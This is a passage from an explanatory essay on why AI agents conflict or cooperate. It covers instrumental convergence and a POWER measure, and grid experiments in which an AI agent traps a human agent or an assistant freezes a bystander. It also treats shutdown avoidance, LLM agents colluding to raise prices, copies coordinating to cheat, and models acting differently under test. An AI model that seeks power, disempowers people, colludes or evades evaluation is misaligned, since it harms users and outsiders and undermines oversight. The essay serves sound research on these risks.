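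The payoffs must also be in a common unit, such as dollars, and the players must value a 50% chance of $100 the same as a certain $50. Suppose we double agent A's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. A would make the same choices as before, but the coco value changes from 3 each to 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. If the payoffs are money, A does have twice as much at stake. But if A's goal is to map a coral reef and B's is to translate a novel, we have no basis for deciding how many points of one equal a point of the other, so the split depends on an arbitrary choice.

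A high coco value also doesn't mean that a relationship is healthy. Suppose player 1 can choose between an outcome worth 2 to each player and one worth 2 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. The coco value is 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, so player 2 pays 1 to avoid harm that player 1 could inflict without losing anything. The blackmailer with the stolen data is in player 1's position. If carrying out the threat would hurt player 1 more than player 2, the threat isn't credible and each player's coco value is 2 again.

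### Different ends, same means

To use the split, we have to know the payoffs, and often we know very little about another agent's goals. Even agents with unrelated goals can conflict over the means to achieve them. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Suppose one agent is organising a chess tournament and another a blood drive. Neither objects to the other's event, but their instrumental goals conflict if both want the town's only hall on Saturday.

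Agents with very different terminal goals may share instrumental goals, such as getting money and computing time, because these help with so many terminal goals. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) turns this idea into a number called POWER. Imagine an agent that moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. Choose the rewards at random, work out how much the agent could collect from its current state if it acted perfectly, and repeat this for many random choices. The average measures how useful the state is to an agent whose goals we don't know. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents the formula, it is

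POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V\*(s) is the most the agent can collect from s onward. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so an agent with a high γ is far-sighted. E is the average over the random rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

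For example, suppose an agent in a hallway must choose one of n rooms and stay there forever, and each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent's POWER is the average reward of the best room, n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 with one room, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine. The general theorem is that states with more options have at least as much POWER for most ways of assigning the rewards.

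### POWER for two agents

With two agents, the reward one can collect depends on what the other does. If we assumed that each agent plays its best reply to the other, the game could have several equilibria, and the POWER of a state would depend on which one we picked. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), a series of experiments at the company Gladstone AI, avoids this problem by having the agents learn one after the other. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI that learns much faster.

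1. H learns the best behaviour for each of many random sets of rewards, while A moves at random.
2. The experimenters freeze H's behaviour. A then learns the best behaviour for its own random rewards against each frozen version of H.
3. For every pair of positions, they average what each agent can expect to collect. This gives H's POWER and A's POWER in that state.

The simplest version uses a 3-by-3 grid. Each agent can be in any of the nine cells, and the two agents can share a cell, so there are 81 joint states.

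When the two agents always have identical rewards, they also have identical POWER, with a correlation of 1. H has slightly more POWER when A is in the centre and H is in a corner (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914). A learns last and plays better, so H gains more from A's freedom of movement than from its own.

When the rewards are independent, this reverses. H has the most POWER when it is in the centre and A is stuck in a corner, and the correlation between the agents' POWER is about −0.5. States that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their terminal goals are unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment by default.

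They then mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. So in this grid, agents need somewhat similar goals just to avoid conflict over means. Mixing the cases in another way could give a different figure.

The sequel uses a maze with 31 open cells. Harris and simonsdsuo also prohibited the agents from occupying the same cell, so one could physically block the other's path. All the goals were independent. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

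| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The obstacle made short-sighted agents less opposed. Each loses an option when the other stands right next to it, so they have a common interest in keeping apart. But it made far-sighted agents more opposed, because A could trap H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER was highest exactly when H was in one of the two cells where A could cut off H's escape. In the experiments, trapping H started to matter to A fairly abruptly, somewhere above γ = 0.9. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead gets little from trapping another, since most of the benefit comes later.

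### From the grid to real agents

Agents with unrelated goals end up at odds even when they can walk through each other, partly because of how the experiment defines a goal. Each agent gets a random reward for every joint state, so H's reward depends on where A is standing. When A moves one cell, H faces a completely new set of rewards. "Independent goals" here therefore means unrelated preferences about the same things, as when two people decorate one living room.

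Many agents have goals about different things. Suppose H and A each cared only about their own position and could still occupy the same cell. Then H's POWER would depend only on where H was, and A's only on where A was, so the correlation between the two over all 81 joint states would be exactly zero. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes a similar point about its experiments on groups of learning agents. If the agents learn independently and each acts on a private copy of the environment, the correlation between their goals makes no difference. The negative correlations in the maze and the grid are therefore evidence only about agents that share something both care about, such as a server or a road.

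Freezing H also matters, because H learned in a world where A moved at random and can't adapt when A starts to act with a purpose. This may be a fair picture of a person facing a vastly faster AI, which is what Harris and simonsdsuo had in mind, but two shopping agents built on similar models can both adapt. The agents in the grid also can't talk, trade or promise anything, so H can't offer A something in return for leaving the corridor open. In the vendors' game, the whole improvement from $400 to $680 came from such a deal.

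Correlation is a poor measure of how well two agents' goals fit together because it averages over all outcomes, which is misleading when a capable agent aims for one in particular. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and two agents, A and H, rank 99 of them in the same order. The remaining outcome is A's favourite and H's worst. The correlation between their rankings is about 0.94, but if A gets its way, H gets its worst outcome.

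Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge showing only that misalignment by default can happen, not how often it does. They describe only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran.

Some evidence suggests that the agent's objective matters as much as the space it shares. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put an assistant, its user and a bystander into 400 randomly generated 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened over the next three steps, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant moved at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

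The highest and lowest rates both came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost influence in 96% of grids when this assistant tried to infer its user's goal and help achieve it, but in only 27% when it tried to maximise its user's influence instead. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because its user had no reason to go there.

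With an assistant that counted the bystander's influence equally with the user's, the bystander gained influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where it had lost influence, and its influence didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user collected less reward, so some of the conflict was real, and the assistant couldn't remove it just by giving the bystander's influence more weight. Like H, though, the bystander followed a fixed routine and couldn't respond to what the assistant did.

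### Do agents seek power by default?

POWER averages over random goals, while an actual agent has particular ones. Thorstad argues that such averages tell us little about what the agent will do. Even if something is useful for many goals, agents won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get it. Money, for example, would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

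Thorstad also tests the theorems with a thought experiment. In the usual model, an agent avoids being shut down because shutdown is a single state with no further options. Suppose we replace that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep in various ways. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most random agents would be at least as likely to go there as anywhere else. If we believe that, we have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. But if we doubt it because a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, we also shouldn't draw conclusions about shutdown from counting states.

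The argument is convincing against the simple version of the theorem, but less so against the worry about two agents and one hall. That worry doesn't depend on counting anything, and in that case we know what both agents need.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea of convergence but also a limit to it. In this framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of results, including gambles between them. If an agent with random goals chooses between two positions, one of which offers everything the other does and more, it is more likely to choose the one with more options, because it can't do worse there and may do better. It is almost certain to choose that position if the extra options would let it improve on its best plan whatever it wanted.

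Most real choices open some options and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three become equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers X, because Y leaves a one-in-six chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers Y, because its chance of getting that outcome is a half in Y and a third in X. If we don't know which kind of agent it is, we can't predict its choice by asking which position gives it more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could avoid this problem.

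The limit matters less for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would give it almost every option. It matters more in a world of many agents of similar strength, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things. Most LLM agents that trade, book or negotiate for their users are in a world like that. Convergence is a reason to expect that they will want the same server, but not that each will try to take over the data centre.

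Tarsney also asks whether one agent's power must come at another's expense. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that they would agree to any toppings another asked for. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But if they want different toppings and refuse to defer, one friend can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't block it.

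Tarsney leaves open exactly when agents have reason to disempower each other. Stavrianos had already tried to extend POWER to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, partly to find out whether advanced agents would fight over resources. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. It only conjectures a general link between how aligned the agents are and how scarce POWER is. There is no such theorem for mixed-motive games, which are the usual case.

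### Issue by issue

Two agents may agree on one issue and conflict on another, and a single number may not show this difference. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment separately for each issue. In the simplest case, misalignment is the probability that two agents picked at random from a group have incompatible goals on that issue. If ten agents split evenly between two incompatible goals, the probability is 5/9, or about 0.56. If nine have one goal and one has the other, it is 0.2. In a large group split evenly between k incompatible goals, it approaches (k − 1)/k.

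Goals can also conflict partially, and agents can care about an issue to different degrees. So for each pair of agents, Kierans and colleagues multiply the degree of conflict, from 0 to 1, by √(w₁w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are how much the two agents care about the issue. They then average the results over all the pairs.

Kierans and colleagues give an example with a customer, a big retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. On groceries, all three pairs have a conflict of only 0.1, because the customer's goal is a quick, cheap order and the others' goal is to sell one. On household goods, the customer's goal is to avoid impulse purchases and the system's is the largest possible bill, so their conflict is 0.9. The retailer and its own system also conflict on household goods, at 0.3, because the retailer wants to clear its stock. The resulting scores are 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household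 goods, which average 0.26. Kierans and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, so the scores illustrate the method and are not findings about shops.

The average can hide the issue that matters most. In their other example, self-driving cars and pedestrians both want to avoid eight kinds of traffic incident but may disagree about how. If conflict is as high as possible on every issue, their weights give one car and one pedestrian a conflict score of 0.70 on hitting pedestrians. The average over all eight issues is only 0.21, because the pedestrian cares little about the car's speed or whether it runs a red light.

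Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out gains from combining goals, changes over time and differences in power. The first omission is the most serious for predicting conflict, because two pairs of agents can have the same misalignment score but very different prospects of a deal. Suppose two agents disagree completely about a delivery date and a colour. Agent A cares 1.0 about the date and 0.04 about the colour, and agent B the other way round. The score on each issue is √(1.0 × 0.04) = 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if both agents cared 0.2 about both issues. But the first pair can trade, with A choosing the date and B the colour, so each gets nearly everything it wants. The second pair has nothing to trade, and each agent can get only about half of what it wants.

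### From conflicting interests to fights

Suppose two agents, A and B, have unrelated tasks and both need a server that can run only one job tonight. Before knowing anything about the tasks, we could use POWER to guess that both agents would want access and that each would lose something if the other had it. We could use an issue-by-issue score to find that they disagree only about the server and agree about file formats and backups. If we also know that A's job is worth $100 to A, that B's is worth $60 to B, and that both jobs fail if both agents start them, we can calculate the coco value. It is $50 each, so A should run its job and pay B $50.

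We still don't know whether A and B will fight over the server. If B can't trust A to pay after the job has run, B has a reason to start its own job. If A thinks B is bluffing and B's job is worth only $5, A may offer too little. Neither case changes the payoffs or any of the three measures.

Kalai and Kalai's longer paper gives an example in which differing beliefs can make cooperation harder. Two wrestlers are competing for a $1,000 prize, with a $500 bonus to share if they put on a good show instead of really fighting. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma if the wrestlers are evenly matched. If they agree on who would probably win, they can stage the match and divide the $1,500 accordingly. But if each woke up feeling especially strong, they may disagree about who would win. Kalai and Kalai suggest that they hold a private practice bout and then stage the public match, with $1,250 for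 the winner of the practice bout and $250 for the loser. Two agents that have no harmless way to test their strength, or can't enforce the payment afterwards, may have to fight to find out who is stronger.

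## How repeated dealings keep cooperation stable

Two agents that share a server for a single night may have no way to enforce a deal. If they share it every night, each has something to lose by cheating, because the other can refuse to cooperate afterwards. Repetition can keep a mutualism going without a contract or goodwill, but only if both agents value future benefits enough.

### How much the future has to matter

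We can use the prisoner's dilemma to work out how much is enough. The payoffs are the same as before: T = 5 for the temptation to defect, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation and P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection.

Suppose both agents play grim trigger, where each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round, so that each round of delay multiplies a payoff by δ, as with the discount factor γ in the formula for POWER. This weight reflects both the agent's patience and the chance of another round. For a perfectly patient agent with a 90% chance of another round, δ is 0.9.

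An agent that always cooperates gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so defecting pays only if it expects less than one later round on average. If the temptation rose to 9, the weight would have to be at least 0.75.

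A milder punishment deters cheating only if agents put more weight on the future. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. An agent can defect against it once and then go back to cooperating. The defector gains 2 now but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, so it comes out ahead unless δ is at least two thirds.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can sustain many arrangements besides mutual cooperation. By the folk theorem, in its simplest form, agents that put enough weight on the future can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to some equilibrium of the one-round game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a version in which the threats are credible. After a defection, the agents return to the one-round equilibrium, where none gains by changing its move alone, so each has reason to carry out the punishment.

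The theorem's weakness is that it allows so many outcomes. If both agents defect in every round whatever the other does, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so permanent defection is still an equilibrium. Lopsided arrangements can last too. Suppose A cooperates in every round and B only in every second round. A averages 1.5 per round and B averages 4. A would get only 1 per round if both defected permanently, so a patient A accepts the arrangement. The theorem also applies equally to cooperation that harms outsiders, such as the petrol stations' high prices. It therefore shows which outcomes can last, but we need other evidence to predict which will happen.

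### Known endings and honest mistakes

If both agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten because there are no later rounds in which defection could be punished. They also defect in round nine, since cooperating then can't change what happens in round ten. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

The argument requires each agent to be sure that the other will follow it to its conclusion. If A thinks that B might be playing tit-for-tat, A may do better by cooperating until near the end. The argument also fails if the ending is random, because no round is certain to be the last. But many AI agents will know when their dealings end, for example because a contract expires on Friday or a company has announced when it will retire a model.

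Mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, perhaps because a message arrives late. Two grim-trigger agents make 70 moves in 35 rounds, and the chance that all 70 go right is about 49%. So about half of such pairs will be defecting permanently by then, although neither agent meant to cheat.

When two agents play tit-for-tat, a single mistake can make them take turns defecting. If A defects by mistake, B defects in the next round while A cooperates, then A defects while B cooperates. Each averages 2.5 points per round, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, until another mistake either restores cooperation or makes both defect at the same time. In the long run, with rare mistakes, each averages 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

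An agent can stop a feud by forgiving. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) includes a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. When two such agents take turns defecting, one of them has a defection to answer in each round, so the feud lasts ten rounds on average. The drawback is that a constant defector gets a payoff of 5 instead of 1 whenever the generous agent forgives it.

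Another strategy, called "win-stay, lose-shift," repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0. If one of two agents using it defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and get 1, so both then cooperate again. But against a constant defector, this strategy cooperates every second round and gets 0 each time it does.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won. It won again in a larger tournament, although the entrants had seen the results of the first. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy should retaliate promptly, forgive, be easy to understand and never defect first.

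Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any single match, because it defects only in reply. It won Axelrod's tournaments by doing well with many partners that were willing to cooperate, so a different set of entrants could have produced a different winner. It also does badly when players make mistakes. In 1995 Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu found that a generous version works well among players that haven't adapted to mistakes, and that a contrite version, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes without hitting back, works even better among players that have.

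### What changes for AI agents

The discount condition assumes that an agent that cheats will meet the same partner again, and that the partner will recognise it and remember what it did. Any of these assumptions can fail for AI agents. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round, but half the time the partner's memory is wiped between rounds and it cooperates as if they had never met. The chance that the agents meet again and the partner remembers is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, so cooperation fails even though the agents will probably meet again.

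Easily obtained new identities have the same effect, because an agent that cheats can escape punishment by registering under a new name before the next round. A marketplace can prevent this by charging for each new name. With δ at 0.9, the fee would have to be at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2, to cancel the gain of 2 from cheating. Partners could instead distrust newcomers for a few rounds. Both measures also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

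Copies make it harder to decide whom to punish. Suppose one company runs ten copies of an agent, each dealing with a different partner. If the partners share their records and all retaliate when any copy cheats, the company gains 2 once from a single cheat and loses 20 in every later round. This deters a copy from cheating alone. But if all ten copies cheat at once, the company gains 20 and loses 20 in every later round, so the threshold is 0.5 again. Ten copies of one program could coordinate this far more easily than ten human employees.

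Fast rounds mostly help cooperation. Hardly anyone values money a second from now less than money now, so if rounds last a second, impatience barely lowers δ. Speed also makes collusion easier, as with the petrol stations that matched price cuts immediately, and it makes feuds worse. At one round per second, two tit-for-tat agents could each make 28,800 moves in an eight-hour night before their owners noticed anything wrong. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, expect people to oversee such agents by approving a general policy, because the agents will act too quickly and often for anyone to approve each move.

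### Language models in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models into a version of Axelrod's tournament. Most of their tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well gained copies at the expense of the rest. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions across the seven tournaments. They knew the payoffs and the chance that the match would end after each round. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

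| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Only the last row is below the threshold of 0.5, and Gemini's cooperation collapsed there, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. The other eight went to a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round.

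GPT-4o mini and ordinary tit-for-tat died out in the same phase. Tit-for-tat retaliates against defection, so being too trusting isn't enough to explain why GPT-4o mini died out. When the chance of another round is 0.25, a match lasts about 1.3 rounds on average, so most agents that open by cooperating never get to retaliate.

Tit-for-tat came out ahead in only one of the seven tournaments, the one with the older models and a 0.75 chance of another round. It grew from two copies to just three. When that chance was 0.9, win-stay, lose-shift grew from two copies to six among the older models, while tit-for-tat stayed at two. With the newer models, the winner was a program that guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply. The models also adjusted to noise. When the experimenters kept adding a player that moved at random, Gemini's rate of cooperating after being exploited rose from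 3% to 11%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 16% to 23%. All these models are small and old by now, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each core condition only once.

Tewolde and colleagues compared the same six models with and without repetition in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale from 0 (the payoff when everyone defects) to 1 (the payoff when everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 when they played once and 0.59 when they played the same partner with an 80% chance of another round. In a simulated population where the better-scoring models spread, the average with repetition reached 0.99.

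Repetition worked much less well when the models got a new partner each round. They averaged 0.32 when they could see the partner's recent record, and only 0.23 when they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners. In theory the extra information should help, because it lets an agent distinguish a partner that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat. But the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Agents that mostly deal with strangers therefore can't count on a public record to sustain cooperation the way a long relationship does.

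### A market that two agents learned to share

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two repeated games with a continuous range of moves. One was a Cournot game, in which competing firms each decide how much to produce. If one firm produces x and the other y, the first earns 15x − x(x + y), so each extra unit that either firm makes lowers both firms' profit per unit.

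In the one-round equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If both cut production to 3.75, each earns about 28.1. A firm that cheats does best by producing 5.625, which earns it about 31.6. Putting these numbers into the discount condition gives (31.6 − 28.1)/(31.6 − 25), or about 0.53, so the temptation is about as strong as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Both agents began by producing 5. In the second round one of them cut its production to 4, the other followed a round later, and by round five both were producing 3.75. The researchers then made one agent cheat by producing 5.625. The other agent responded roughly as tit-for-tat would. It retaliated by going back up to 5, then forgave the cheating agent by returning to 3.75 after that agent had cut its own production to 2.5.

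Cooperation weakened only near the end, even though the agents knew how many rounds they would play and, by backward induction, should never have cooperated. One agent raised its production to 4.5 in the second-to-last round and played a selfish best reply in the last. For the firms' customers, this cooperation would mean less to buy and higher prices.

In the other game, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent's share is its bid divided by the total of all bids, so if everyone halves their bid, the shares stay the same and everyone saves money. If the whole network is worth 2 to each of two agents, each bids 0.5 in the one-round equilibrium and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. The agents moved towards low bids, but their instructions had explained the advantage and advised them to signal with a low bid, match a low bid and punish a high one. The game therefore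 shows that the model can carry out such a plan, but gives little evidence of whether it would think of one.

When instructed to consider only the current round, the agents settled at the selfish equilibrium. Cooperation also broke down when several agents could see only the total of everyone's moves, and when the agents valued the good very differently. As this difference grew, they switched quite suddenly from cooperating to playing selfish best replies.

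### Shared resources and large groups

When many agents draw on one resource, it is harder to retaliate against only the agent that overuses it, because an agent that retaliates by taking more also hurts everyone who held back. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of LLM agents shared fisheries and pastures, and few models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the models' poor reasoning about the long-term effects of what they took.

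*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examined when such failures start. Four copies of one model each ran a household with solar power by day and a shortfall at night. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve that held up to 60. The reserve refilled fastest when half full. The instructions told each agent to keep its own electricity going for as long as the run lasted and warned that heavy use could reduce what was available later. The agents could cut some of their demand or contribute spare power, but they couldn't talk to each other, and they didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

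The agents preserved the reserve almost perfectly when it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but when it could replace at most 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, usually between rounds 14 and 20. This happened with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Emptying the reserve harmed the agents themselves, because they then had to buy costly power from the grid.

The researchers also calculated what purely selfish agents would do depending on how much weight they gave the future. Agents with a weight of 0.94 or more would have kept the reserve going. The models drained it about as badly as selfish agents with weights between 0.90 and 0.92 would have. No agent could see what another had taken, so a patient selfish agent would save the reserve because it would need the power later, not because it feared retaliation.

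The models may not have discounted the future, since bad planning or a failure to coordinate would look the same. Letting them reason for longer helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the level where the reserve refills fastest dropped from 46% to 10%. The shortfalls for GPT and Grok hardly changed.

Willis and colleagues studied larger groups by having three models write 9,216 strategies as computer code. The models were instructed to write some strategies to be selfish and others to help the group. Each strategy was given the number of players who had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones. In a simulated population, users copied the model and the type of instruction that earned the most. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% is the best, groups of four ended at 57% to 91%, depending on the game. Groups of 64 ended at 4% to 23%, and most of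 their members used strategies written under selfish instructions.

The opposite happened in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, where copying success increased cooperation. The difference makes sense because an agent that cheats its only partner loses that partner's cooperation, while one anonymous cheat in a group of 64 lowers the number of cooperators by only one, which few others will notice or punish. Competition between agents therefore seems to strengthen cooperation when partners can respond to each other individually and to weaken it in large anonymous groups.

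### Cooperation that is only a habit

An agent may cooperate without responding to the incentives. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this in 3,950 games with five models. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, or 20 per player, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with a probability that the players know. When that probability is below a half, the group does best on average by contributing nothing.

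When the risk is zero, every contribution is wasted. Even so, four of the five models contributed when grouped with copies of themselves. The table shows how many units each player gave on average at zero risk.

| Model | Original instructions | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
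| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original instructions mentioned a climate account and a disaster but did not specify the player's goal. Removing the loaded words made little difference. Adding that only the player's own cash mattered nearly stopped the waste in two models and greatly reduced it in a third. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk (7.7 units) and a full share at high risk (20.1 units).

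Such habits can look like skill when every agent in a group is identical. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played with copies of itself, it gave 2 units in nearly every round and always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of Qwen players almost always fell slightly short. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini players had left no margin for a partner that stopped early.

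The researchers also placed single models among scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186, contributing an equal share happened to be the best strategy. Some contributions made no sense, regardless of what the model believed about its partners. For example, with partners that always gave 4, Grok 4.20 contributed an average of 16 more units after the pool had reached its target.

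### Objections to evidence from games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more experiments of this kind are unlikely to tell us how advanced agents will behave. Small changes in wording can change a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. The classic games appear in the training data, so a model may be repeating what it has read. Current models also pursue goals weakly, so they may cooperate because they are bad at being selfish, and that cooperation could disappear as models improve.

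The objection about wording has good support. *GT-HarmBench* found that models mostly defect when the story is removed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that changing the instructions for the same prisoner's dilemma significantly changed how often GPT-5.2 and three other models cooperated. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points, though it only recalculates older published results.

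Huynh and colleagues partly answer this objection by rewording the instructions. Four of the models contributed about as much under two rewordings as they had before, but Grok 4.20's contribution fell from 35 units to 21 under one of the two. Qwen3-235B also varied widely between wordings in how often it stopped in the last round. A model's average contribution can therefore stay fairly stable across wordings even when the behaviour that decides whether its group succeeds changes.

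Researchers have tried several ways to stop models from relying on what they saw in training. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) renames the two moves "blue" and "yellow", but a model could still recognise the payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model can't look up the right move when the ending is random and the opponents include other language models. This rules out copying a recorded match, but a model could still apply the textbook rule that cooperation needs a long future. The energy reserve is a better test because its rules are unusual and the agents had to work out how much was safe to take. Most failed, which suggests that good play in familiar games may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

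The newer studies seem to disagree about whether models pursue their goals. Tewolde and colleagues' models nearly always defected in one-round games and mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating in repeated ones, which looks like a response to incentives. But Huynh and colleagues' models gave away money and got nothing in return. Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions, because Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, and Huynh and colleagues' models wasted less when they were given similar instructions. Still, stating the goal didn't make most of the models weigh the risk, so this objection still applies to them.

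The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and none of these studies rules that out. It proposes measuring separate properties of agents, such as how much they discount future rewards, whether they keep commitments even when this leaves them worse off, and how easily others can exploit them. Researchers would have to infer these properties from what agents do, because agents' answers to questions can be misleading. Three of the five models tested by Huynh and colleagues could usually say whether contributing or keeping the money would pay more at a given level of risk, but they then contributed almost the same amount at every level.

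## Why agents fight when a bargain would suit both

Repeated dealings give agents a reason to cooperate, but two agents that would both gain from a deal may still fight. The best-developed account of how this happens comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when, however the war ends, both would have been better off agreeing to the same result beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting.

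To explain why states go to war, we need to know what kept them from making a deal that would have suited both sides. Some familiar explanations leave this out. No world government stops states from attacking each other, but that doesn't explain why they fight when a deal would do less damage. It also isn't enough that each side expected to gain more from the war than it would lose, because a deal might have given each side even more.

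AI agents can have the same problem without armies. A lawsuit, a price war or a cyberattack also uses up resources that the two sides could have divided. Fearon notes that economists explain costly lawsuits in much the same way.

### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning. Fighting lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15, whoever wins. On average, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight and B gets 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25.

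A prefers any share above 0.5 to a fight. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.25, which means a share for A below 0.75. So both prefer every division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75. These divisions are the bargaining range. In general, if p is A's chance of winning, x is A's share, and a and b are the costs of fighting to A and B, the range is

p − a < x < p + b.

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting has a width of a + b, where a and b are what fighting would cost A and B. If A has a 60% chance of winning a $100,000 legal claim against B, and the fees would be $10,000 for A and $15,000 for B, both sides do better by settling for anything between $50,000 and $75,000.

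A change in strength moves the range but doesn't remove it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.95. A would then get more from a fight than before, but also more from a bargain. Opposed interests don't remove the range either. As in the bike sale, the two sides disagree about the division, but both lose if they fail to agree.

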